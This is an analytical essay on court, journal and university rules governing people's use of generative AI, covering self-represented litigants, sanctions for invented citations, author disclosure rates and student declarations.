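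In 2023, the federal trial court for eastern Missouri told self-represented litigants, but not lawyers, that no part of a filing could be "drafted by any form of generative artificial intelligence" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *Self-Represented Litigants (SRL)*, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Missouri AI Rules Could Impede Access to Justice* (2024) counted at least 22 court rules on AI and found no other that banned its use only by self-represented litigants. The court replaced the ban on 24 September 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, and its current notice makes all filers responsible for the contents of their filings, including anything AI wrote.

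The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas also singled out self-represented parties in 2023, with a rule that warned them AI could produce inaccurate content and required them to verify whatever they used. The rule has applied to lawyers as well since December 2025, according to the court's *General Order Amending Local Rules* (2025).

Other bans cover both lawyers and self-represented parties. Judge Michael Newman of the Southern District of Ohio barred both from using AI to prepare filings, in an order that EDRM's *Judicial Orders* dates to July 2023.

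Disclosure orders usually come with a certificate of accuracy. Since January 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California has required filers to complete a *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) under its General Order 210. Filers name each AI program they used and certify that they checked the facts and law using printed volumes of court decisions, traditional databases "or other reliable means outside of AI". According to the form, the order typically doesn't cover grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools and text polishers. A debtor who writes in a second language can therefore have software rewrite clumsy sentences without declaring it, which Elsevier doesn't allow its authors to do.

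Rules that require accurate filings let filers choose their own tools. For example, Missouri's 16th Circuit Court, a state trial court, has an order covering any pleading with invented legal citations, "AI generated or not".

| Kind of order | Court or judge | Demand on a self-represented filer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on self-represented parties | Eastern District of Missouri | Use no AI drafting | Replaced in September 2024 |
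| General ban | Judge Newman, Southern District of Ohio | Use no AI to prepare a filing | Issued in July 2023 |
| Disclosure and certification | Southern California bankruptcy court | Name the program and certify a check made without AI | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure and certification | 11th and 17th circuits, Florida | Disclose AI use and certify the citations and facts | Displaced in June 2026 |
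| Accuracy rule | All Florida state courts | Cite only authorities that exist, and cite them accurately | In force since June 2026 |
| Accuracy rule with a warning | Eastern District of Texas | Review and verify anything AI produced | Covers all litigants since December 2025 |

### Florida's single duty

Several of Florida's judicial circuits, the regional divisions of its trial courts, had ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. The Florida Supreme Court found these orders reasonable but disliked the "patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations" they had created (*In re: Representations by Signers of Filings*, 2026). It replaced them with one clause in a statewide rule, under which everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Since 15 June 2026, local courts may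 not require anyone to disclose AI use or separately certify accuracy. They may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

This is an improvement for people without lawyers because they have the same duty in every county, and it doesn't depend on what counts as AI. An opponent can still attack a false citation, but can no longer use a local rule to attack a filing because its author didn't disclose using ChatGPT.

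The new duty also covers honest mistakes. The same rule makes signers promise that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of" their knowledge, but the clause on citations has no such qualification, so a tenant who believed that a fake case was real has still made a false representation. Judges must give notice and a hearing before imposing a sanction, which can range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, and they may decide not to impose one. The rule is somewhat unclear about whether a real case that doesn't support the argument is "accurately cited".

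### Exemptions for paid databases

Judge Newman's ban exempted legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, as well as ordinary internet search engines. The *AI Court Rules Tracker*, a project by a Harvard law student, notes that treating Lexis and Westlaw differently from other AI may disadvantage litigants who can't afford them.

A search engine that returns real cases deserves different treatment from a chatbot that may invent them, but legal research companies now also sell generative AI that answers legal questions and makes mistakes. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested these products after LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". According to the summary in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, the paid tools gave incorrect information 17% to 34% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. All of these products have changed since, so current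 error rates may be much lower. The paid tools' lower error rates in 2024 made them worth having, but hardly justified exempting their users from a rule that applies to everyone else.

Lawyers have got into trouble using AI tools made for legal work. In March 2026, a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel and ordered payment of $55,597, according to the database of AI citation cases kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. An Illinois judge's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (19th Circuit Court, 2025) covers such tools by defining AI to include "legal-specific AI applications".

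### One courthouse, several rules

Rules can differ between judges in the same district. The Eastern District of Missouri has no certificate requirement, but Judge Joshua Divine requires every litigant there to certify either that AI will draft no part of any filing or that someone will check what it drafts, according to Husch Blackwell's *Navigating the New Frontier*. In eastern Texas, Judge Marcia Crone added a certificate requirement to the district's general warning in July 2026. Filers in her court must disclose AI drafting and certify that they verified it and gave no confidential information to an unauthorised party (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Disclosure and Certification Requirements for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

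Law firms with cases before many judges have the most orders on generative AI to track, but they have staff to do it. A self-represented person usually has to find only one judge's order, but may not know that such orders exist.

The wording of court rules can also confuse people. A local rule in northern Texas requires litigants to disclose the use of AI in briefs. Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024) reports that a self-represented plaintiff could not have broken the rule by using AI for a complaint. A lawyer would probably know the difference between a brief and a complaint, but many other people would not.

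In a later case in the same district, a man suing Amazon failed to disclose AI use in a motion, and Amazon asked the judge to strike it. The judge declined to sanction him, according to *AI sanction cases archive* (2025). The disclosure rule still gave a large company an extra argument unrelated to whether the motion was right.

### Companies that ask for AI orders

In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation Requires Early In-House Scrutiny* (2026), Lee Barrett, a lawyer at the mortgage company Planet Home Lending, advises companies to ask for an AI order at the start of every case against an opponent without a lawyer. The order would require the opponent to disclose AI help in each filing and to verify every citation and key fact. Barrett calls the request a "template‑driven, low‑cost early motion" and also recommends asking for the opponent's prompts and chat histories. According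 to a note at the end, AI drafted an "immaterial amount" of the article.

Companies have a legitimate complaint about the cost of checking false citations. But a motion that costs a company little may take a self-represented person days to answer, even if no one has found an error. Unlike an author who discloses AI use to a journal editor, a litigant discloses it to an adversary, who can use the disclosure to demand more documents.

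Courts have resisted the broadest demands for information about litigants' AI use. In a Michigan case, the defendants asked for all information about a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI. The judge refused, partly because granting the request would have exposed the plaintiff's thinking about the case, according to The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate*.

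In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado in March 2026, Archie Morgan sued a former employer for discrimination without hiring a lawyer. Morgan appeared to have put confidential documents from the case into an AI tool. The company asked the judge to make Morgan name the tool and to restrict what either side could upload. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell ordered Morgan to name it. She also barred both sides from giving confidential material to an AI provider unless the provider's contract forbade training on the material and guaranteed its deletion on request.

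The restriction in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, has a sound purpose, since the documents could include other employees' medical or personnel records. It applies equally to both parties, but probably only one of them could afford a tool that qualifies. Braswell acknowledged that the order would rule out most or all cheap mainstream AI for work involving confidential information, and that such a restriction "disadvantages pro se litigants". She let Morgan use AI for anything else and warned the parties not to label too much information confidential.

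### Who gets punished, and how

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, and in October 2026 it had 1,492 American entries. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. These figures don't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

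The entries allow a rough comparison of punishments. The table sorts 46 American entries dated 31 March to 8 April 2026 by the most serious outcome recorded in the database.

| Most serious outcome | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 8 | 0 |
| Warning or admonishment | 16 | 4 |
| Order to explain or show cause | 2 | 5 |
| Filing struck | 1 | 0 |
| Costs, reprimand, disqualification or similar | 1 | 5 |
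| Claim, case or appeal dismissed | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 14 |

Three-quarters of the self-represented litigants got a warning or nothing, while more than a third of the lawyers received a personal sanction. But all four dismissals were against people without lawyers. The database lists AI misuse as the reason for two of them. The other two cases may also have failed on their merits, and nine days of decisions are too few to calculate precise rates. The difference still makes sense, because a judge can punish a lawyer without ending the client's case, which isn't an option when the litigant has no lawyer.

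Lawyers receive money penalties more often than people who represent themselves. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000. Strom reported in March 2026 that at least 24 self-represented litigants had faced monetary sanctions. The largest was an award of more than $66,000 in legal fees against a man who had kept filing fake citations after apologising for earlier ones. Even if the number of sanctioned litigants had tripled by October, it would be about 8% of the entries for self-represented litigants, against 27% for lawyers.

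Two decisions show how much penalties can depend on the judge. In February 2024, the Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed Jonathan Karlen's appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 because his brief cited 22 fictitious cases and lacked several required parts. Karlen, a business owner without a lawyer, said he had paid a consultant he believed was an attorney to write it. Eight months earlier, a federal judge had fined two New York lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Their fine was half of what Karlen was ordered to pay, although the judge found that they had misled the court and Karlen appears to have been more honest.

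Oscar Brownfield, a former substitute teacher suing an Oklahoma school district, used AI to write a motion that accused the district's lawyers of misconduct and cited fictitious cases. The district asked for $7,000, but in March 2026 the magistrate judge set the fine at $500, about what one defence lawyer charged for two hours. According to EDRM's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* (2026), the judge took into account Brownfield's candour, his lack of a lawyer and his efforts to put things right, including a course on AI ethics that cost him $1,800.

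### Are existing duties enough?

Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm (a former federal judge) and Daniel Brown argued in 2023 that disclosure and certification orders were probably unnecessary because existing rules already let judges punish false filings. They wrote that the new orders were inconsistent, often vague about what AI meant, and likely to discourage people without lawyers from using tools that could help them.

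Later events have supported much of this. Florida's court abolished its local orders because they were inconsistent. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. Courts have punished false citations under Rule 11 without needing proof that AI wrote them.

But the argument fits lawyers better than people without lawyers. Lawyers know about Rule 11, read about sanctions in the professional press and expect to appear in court again. A self-represented person may be in court once in their life. If they don't learn that chatbots invent cases until a judge fines them, they learn it too late for it to help. A fine is also easier to justify if the court warned them beforehand.

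It is less clear that warnings work. The Eastern District of Texas began warning self-represented litigants in 2023, and two years later its judges reported an increasing number of filings with unverified AI content. But AI use grew so much in that period that the number might have been higher without the warning. The warning was also in the district's local rules, where someone without legal training is unlikely to look.

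A certificate is a good way to reach people without lawyers, because they have to read and sign it when they file. Above the signature line on every filing, a court could print a statement that the signer has looked up each case, a warning that AI tools sometimes invent cases, and the address of a free site for checking them. Florida's local courts could print only the warning and the address, because the state's highest court has barred them from adding their own certificates. Either version would give self-represented people the notice they need without making them tell their opponents how they wrote the document.

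### Help that courts can provide

The Eastern Missouri court's website offers forms, answers to common questions and links to legal aid, though court staff cannot give legal advice. Some organisations have built AI tools to help. *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* (Soliman, 2026) describes Pro Se Pal, a chatbot for the federal court in northern New York that answers procedural questions and helps people draft papers for defending a civil case. The nonprofit Housing Court Answers and New York University have built an AI assistant that explains tenants' rights. Neither tool replaces a lawyer. Pro Se Pal's drafting help is also limited to defendants, whereas the recent growth in people without lawyers has been among plaintiffs.

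Soliman also suggests that courts give self-represented people access to citation-checking products such as Westlaw Edge, which would require money and training. The New York State Bar Association's task force on AI worried that poorer people would otherwise be left with inferior tools.

Courts could start by checking citations themselves. Self-represented litigants in eastern Missouri already upload their documents through a court website, and software could look up each citation during the upload and list any case it can't find. This would catch most invented cases while the litigant could still remove them and before the other side had paid anyone to look for them. It would miss real cases that the filer has misdescribed, which the database recorded in 14 of the 32 self-represented entries in the table.

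## Whether the rules protect trust

Journals, universities and courts say their AI rules protect trust, but people rely on these institutions for different things. Someone who reads a journal article trusts that the named authors did the work, that the figures are right, and that somebody will answer for any errors. Authors and students trust the institution to treat them fairly. A rule can protect one of these kinds of trust while doing nothing for another, or damaging it.

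### What each kind of rule can protect

A ban on AI mainly protects the belief that the named person did the work. It can do this in a supervised exam, where an invigilator can see whether anybody is using AI. For work done at home, a ban can mislead. Ansari, drawing on Dawson and colleagues, points out that even when students are likely to break a ban, people interpret the marks as if everyone had kept it. A detector can make this worse, because markers may assume that every unflagged essay is the student's own. An employer who reads the transcript may then know less than if the university had allowed AI and said so. The master's programme that banned AI in admissions essays had the same problem, since most of its 2025 applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as AI-written.

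A disclosure rule gives readers information that nobody has verified. If writers disclose their AI use honestly, readers know roughly who did the work and which parts to check for the errors AI tends to make. The disclosure makes someone responsible for the text only if it includes a statement to that effect.

An accuracy rule protects the accuracy of a document and makes a person responsible for it, as Florida's rule does for everyone who signs a court filing. A university can't use such a rule to determine whether a student is able to write an essay.

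Writers' trust in an institution depends on how staff enforce its rules, so no rule about writing directly protects that trust. Disclosure rules don't work without it. Loughborough University says that asking students to declare AI use "assumes that students believe an honest answer will be interpreted fairly".

| What people trust | Prohibition rule | Disclosure rule | Accuracy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
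| The named person did the work | Protects it under supervision | Protects it if writers answer honestly | Does not protect it |
| The content is accurate | Does little | Shows readers what to check | Protects it where someone can check |
| Someone answers for errors | Does little | Depends on the wording | Protects it |
| The institution deals fairly | At risk if staff enforce by suspicion | At risk if readers mark down honest writers | Less at risk, because the evidence is visible |

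### How many authors disclose

The main evidence on journal rules comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). He and Bu looked for AI policies at 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found one at about 70% of them. Of the journals with a policy, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, and two left disclosure to the author. One of those two explained that its staff could not screen for AI consistently. The other, an environmental economics journal, relied on a rule that held authors solely responsible for any coding errors, wrong facts or plagiarised text that came from AI.

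He and Bu then estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. They counted the adjectives in each group of abstracts and found the mix of human and AI writing that best explained the frequencies. The share of AI text rose steeply from 2023 in journals with and without a policy. Average monthly growth, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.72). Results were similar within each field of science, for open-access and subscription journals, and for English-speaking and other countries. Three other measures of AI text showed the same trend.

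This result is weaker evidence about disclosure rules than the paper's title implies. An author who uses AI and declares it has followed the rule, so growth in AI text doesn't show that the rule failed. Most of the journals explicitly allow AI for writing and editing. The 27 bans were also too few for He and Bu to analyse separately, so the study can't show whether banning AI reduces its use.

A better test of a disclosure rule is whether authors disclose. He and Bu obtained the full text of 164,579 papers and searched the 75,172 from 2023 or later for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found 76, or about 0.1%. In early 2023 only 0.01% of papers had such a statement, and by the first quarter of 2025 the share had reached 0.43%. For that quarter, they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures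 appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all journals had one, so there is little sign that the policies prompted disclosure.

### How far to trust the count

He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy. Publishing a paper takes months, so many authors may have submitted before their journal had any rule. He and Bu therefore warn that their results don't necessarily show that the policies are ineffective. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more of the journals began to require disclosure, too late to affect most of the papers in the study.

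The method for detecting AI text can't distinguish polishing from drafting, so some of the 40 papers may have used AI in ways that their journals exempt. It may also mistake formulaic technical prose or the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text, but this would not explain the growth, because both kinds of writing existed before ChatGPT. The figure of 40 also comes from comparing different measures, an estimated share of AI content and a count of papers with disclosure statements. It is based on about 20 disclosures at most, because the full-text sample has only 4,513 papers from 2025.

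A more important limitation is that He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections. In their own survey of policies, the second most common place for a disclosure was a section just before the references, where Elsevier wants it. Their search also could not have found statements in cover letters and submission forms, which never reach the published paper. Among submissions to 13 American medical journals, Perlis and colleagues found that 2.7% of authors declared AI use, many times the rate that He and Bu found in print. But even if He and Bu's search missed nine disclosures in every ten, only about 1% of papers since 2023 would have had one.

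A rate this low also makes silence uninformative. Readers should ideally be able to infer from a missing statement that the authors used no AI. If a share u of authors used AI, and a share s of those authors say so, then

chance that a paper without a statement used AI = u(1 − s) / (1 − u × s)

He and Bu's figures for early 2025 imply that about 17.2% of papers used AI, 40 times the 0.43% that disclosed it. If a paper has no disclosure statement, the estimated chance that it used AI falls only to 16.8%, so the rule gives its readers almost no information about whether AI was used.

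### What a dedicated section changes

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, used a language model to find the AI statements in papers for two conferences. ICLR 2026 encouraged authors to put the statement in a separate section, and 64% of the 19,525 submissions had one. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology, authors could disclose in the main text or in a submission checklist, and 40% of the 3,216 accepted papers contained a disclosure.

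A prompt at the right moment probably explains part of the contrast with He and Bu. Some of the academics interviewed for the DAISY disclosure form had never thought of declaring language help, and a heading that every author has to fill in or leave out would have raised the matter. Other explanations are that computer scientists know AI tools better and may feel less embarrassed about using them, that the conference papers are more recent, and that Mohapatra and Pruthi counted statements about code and data as well as writing. The gap between the two conferences doesn't prove that a separate section works better than a checklist, since one figure covers all submissions and the other only accepted papers.

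A missing disclosure statement is more informative when more authors disclose. Suppose that 80% of the ICLR authors used AI and that every statement was true. The 64% who disclosed would then be four in five of the users, and a paper without a statement would have a 44% chance of involving AI, compared with 80% for papers in general. That is a real improvement, but readers still could not tell whether a particular paper without a statement involved AI.

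It also makes a disclosure less conspicuous. A second-language author who includes a statement is in the majority at ICLR but stands out at a journal where one paper in a thousand has one.

### What a standard statement tells a reader

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that had no authors in common. In it, the authors declare that a language model helped refine the language but had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and that they take full responsibility. The detector Pangram classified the statement itself as AI-written. Mohapatra and Pruthi conclude that authors may be disclosing to satisfy the policy rather than to inform anyone.

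The statement may still be true in many of the 95 papers, because polishing was by far the most common use that authors declared. Any official template, including the one Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend, would also produce identical wording. But an author who had AI write half the paper could paste in the same text. Only the sentence about responsibility remains useful however the authors used AI, because an editor can hold them to it.

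Yet most disclosures omit that sentence. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists what a disclosure should contain, and 71% wanted authors to accept responsibility. Only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones did so. The respondents also rated how necessary it was to disclose AI help with 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing new hypotheses 3.54 and translating a paper 3.31. They thought authors rarely needed to disclose editing for readability. But 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Authors may use AI far more for editing, or they may find it the easiest use to admit.

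Readers and writers also differ on when AI use needs to be disclosed. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people descriptions of writers using AI in various ways and had them imagine being either the reader or the writer. Those imagining themselves as readers were more likely to think disclosure necessary. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary and writers thought it less so. A rule that lets writers judge which uses need disclosure will therefore tend to miss the uses readers most want to know about.

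### Students who leave the form blank

Students don't always complete compulsory AI declarations. At King's Business School in London, 74% of students failed to complete the declaration on their coursework coversheet, according to Ansari. QS Insights Magazine instead describes the 74% as the share of AI users who did not declare their use. On Ansari's wording, some of the students who left the form blank may have used no AI and seen nothing to declare. In a separate survey of 94 Brazilian law students that Ansari cites, 71% said they did not indicate AI use in their work. These figures don't show whether students were hiding something, had misunderstood the rule or had forgotten the form.

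Smaller trials have gone better. At the University of Cape Town, every student in one course completed an AI declaration designed for it, and only a handful seemed to be dishonest. HERDSA's *'Don't be sorry, just declare it'* describes a similar approach, to which 214 students responded well over two runs of a course. In both cases, the people who ran the courses supplied the evidence and couldn't check most of the answers. Still, a teacher who explains the form, uses it in the course and reads what students write probably gets more honest answers than one who relies on a box on a coversheet.

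Students may also lie on the form. An article in Times Higher Education points out that a student who writes "I did not use AI" has met the requirement whether or not it is true. In a survey of more than 6,000 students at British universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026). That is encouraging, but the figure is probably too high, since people tend to overstate their honesty in surveys. Even so, about a third did not say they would comply.

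### What an honest statement leaves out

Even a complete and truthful disclosure may not give readers the information they need. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that a disclosure statement records where the author used a model but not whether the author can understand, justify and defend the resulting claims. Mirończuk calls this capacity "authorial warrant" and thinks responsible authorship depends on it.

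In this argument, there are two ways of delegating work to AI. In routine delegation, the model's output doesn't ordinarily affect the substance of the author's judgement, as when it formats references or corrects the language. In cognitive delegation, the author uses the output to decide something, such as which method to choose or how to read the data. The same task can be either. An ecologist might ask a model for twenty papers on bird migration, then assess each one and search for others. If she instead treats the list as the relevant literature, the model's output determines what counts as evidence. In both cases, she could write "used AI to find references" in her disclosure.

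Mirończuk doesn't object to authors delegating cognitive work to AI as long as they evaluate the output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code or comparing an interpretation with alternatives. For language editing, they check whether the new wording has changed the meaning. Requiring this check of second-language authors is more useful than requiring a printed disclosure statement, because it addresses the harm that AI editing can do and doesn't make them reveal anything about their English.

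On this view, a better declaration would ask authors to confirm that they followed sound practices instead of listing the tools they used. Mirończuk concedes that a dishonest author could sign that too. Questioning the author, in a thesis defence or through replies to peer reviewers, is a stronger check, although nobody has yet tested how fair or effective it would be for AI use. Written replies seem preferable for journals because they are already part of peer review, add no work for the editor, and let an author who thinks well but speaks English slowly answer as convincingly as anyone. However, the author could also have AI draft the replies, a weakness that live questioning avoids.

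### When readers find out later

One good experiment supports disclosure rules. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as strep throat and hearing loss. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, no AI had produced them. Some participants saw a label stating that AI had edited or generated the post, while others saw a label denying any AI use, or no label. A final group saw no label but was told afterwards of news reports that the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

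Disclosure up front lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the labels "edited" and "generated". It left the CDC's trustworthiness unchanged (a difference of −0.01), whereas trustworthiness fell by 0.51 points among participants who learned of the AI use later. For the agency's perceived expertise, Long and colleagues reported only a combined drop for early and late disclosure, so it is unclear whether early disclosure alone lowered it.

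People who saw an AI label also learned less from the posts. The paper reports this as 17% less information, but its model implies 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly. At the average score of 6.32 out of 8, that is a drop of roughly three percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

The best argument for disclosure rules is that hidden AI use can harm people other than the author who hides it. If readers discover that a journal's authors have been quietly using AI, they may trust the journal less, along with those of its authors who used none. An author deciding whether to disclose has little reason to consider this harm, so an editor who wants to prevent it has a reason to require disclosure even from authors who would be better off keeping quiet.

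The experiment only partly supports the argument. Everyone in the final group learned of the concealment, whereas most undisclosed AI use in journals is never discovered. The experiment took place in December 2024, when AI writing was less common than it is now, and participants judged a well-known agency on uncontroversial topics. They might react more strongly to undisclosed AI use in a drug trial, or barely at all if AI had corrected a paragraph in an ecology paper.

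### Who pays when most people stay silent

In the CDC experiment, disclosing AI use lowered the agency's credibility but also saved its reputation. Under a journal's disclosure rule, the author loses credibility while the journal keeps its readers' trust. This arrangement is easier to defend if every author who uses AI discloses it, but He and Bu estimate that about one in 40 does. Readers of the other 39 papers see no statement and may assume that the authors wrote without AI.

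The rule also applies more often in some countries than in others. He and Bu found that AI text grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries than in those from English-speaking ones, and fastest in China. Researchers in non-English-speaking countries therefore more often have to choose between the penalty for disclosing AI use and the risk of being caught hiding it than colleagues who write English easily.

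Students face the same choice with less protection. Wonkhe (2026) divides them into those determined to use AI whatever the rules, those who give in under pressure, and those who avoid it or limit themselves to uses they think ethical. Declaration forms and detectors have little effect on the determined, who can lie on the form and disguise the text. They are more likely to catch students who give in under pressure, and Wonkhe reports that students who qualify for a bursary are more driven by time pressure. The University of Economics – Varna summarises research by Vetter and colleagues as finding that students who disclose AI use are more likely to face accusations than those who hide it. If that holds generally, universities that use the form are gathering evidence mainly against students who trusted them enough to fill it in. The blog post *Proof or it didn't happen* similarly argues that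 declarations combined with detection "can only catch honest students or incompetent AI users".

Alex Glynn, a critic of undeclared AI use in research, draws the opposite lesson. He told The Scientist that failing to disclose is "a lie", and that publishers should remove vague exemptions for "light editing" and retract papers with clear improper AI use sooner. He is right that vague rules help dishonest writers, who can claim they thought their use was minor. Faster retraction would also shift some of the burden from people who disclose to people who conceal. But if even minor AI corrections must be declared, more people will have something to declare, and most of them will be writers who needed the help. Faster retraction would also fall first on papers whose AI use is easy to spot.

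A journal could get the same clarity by exempting language help from disclosure and asking every author, with or without AI, to sign one sentence accepting responsibility for the text. This would protect accuracy and accountability without singling out authors who used AI. The journal could then require disclosure only when AI drafted the argument or analysed the data. Readers would no longer learn who had help with their English, but they rarely learn that now, since only one in 40 users discloses it.
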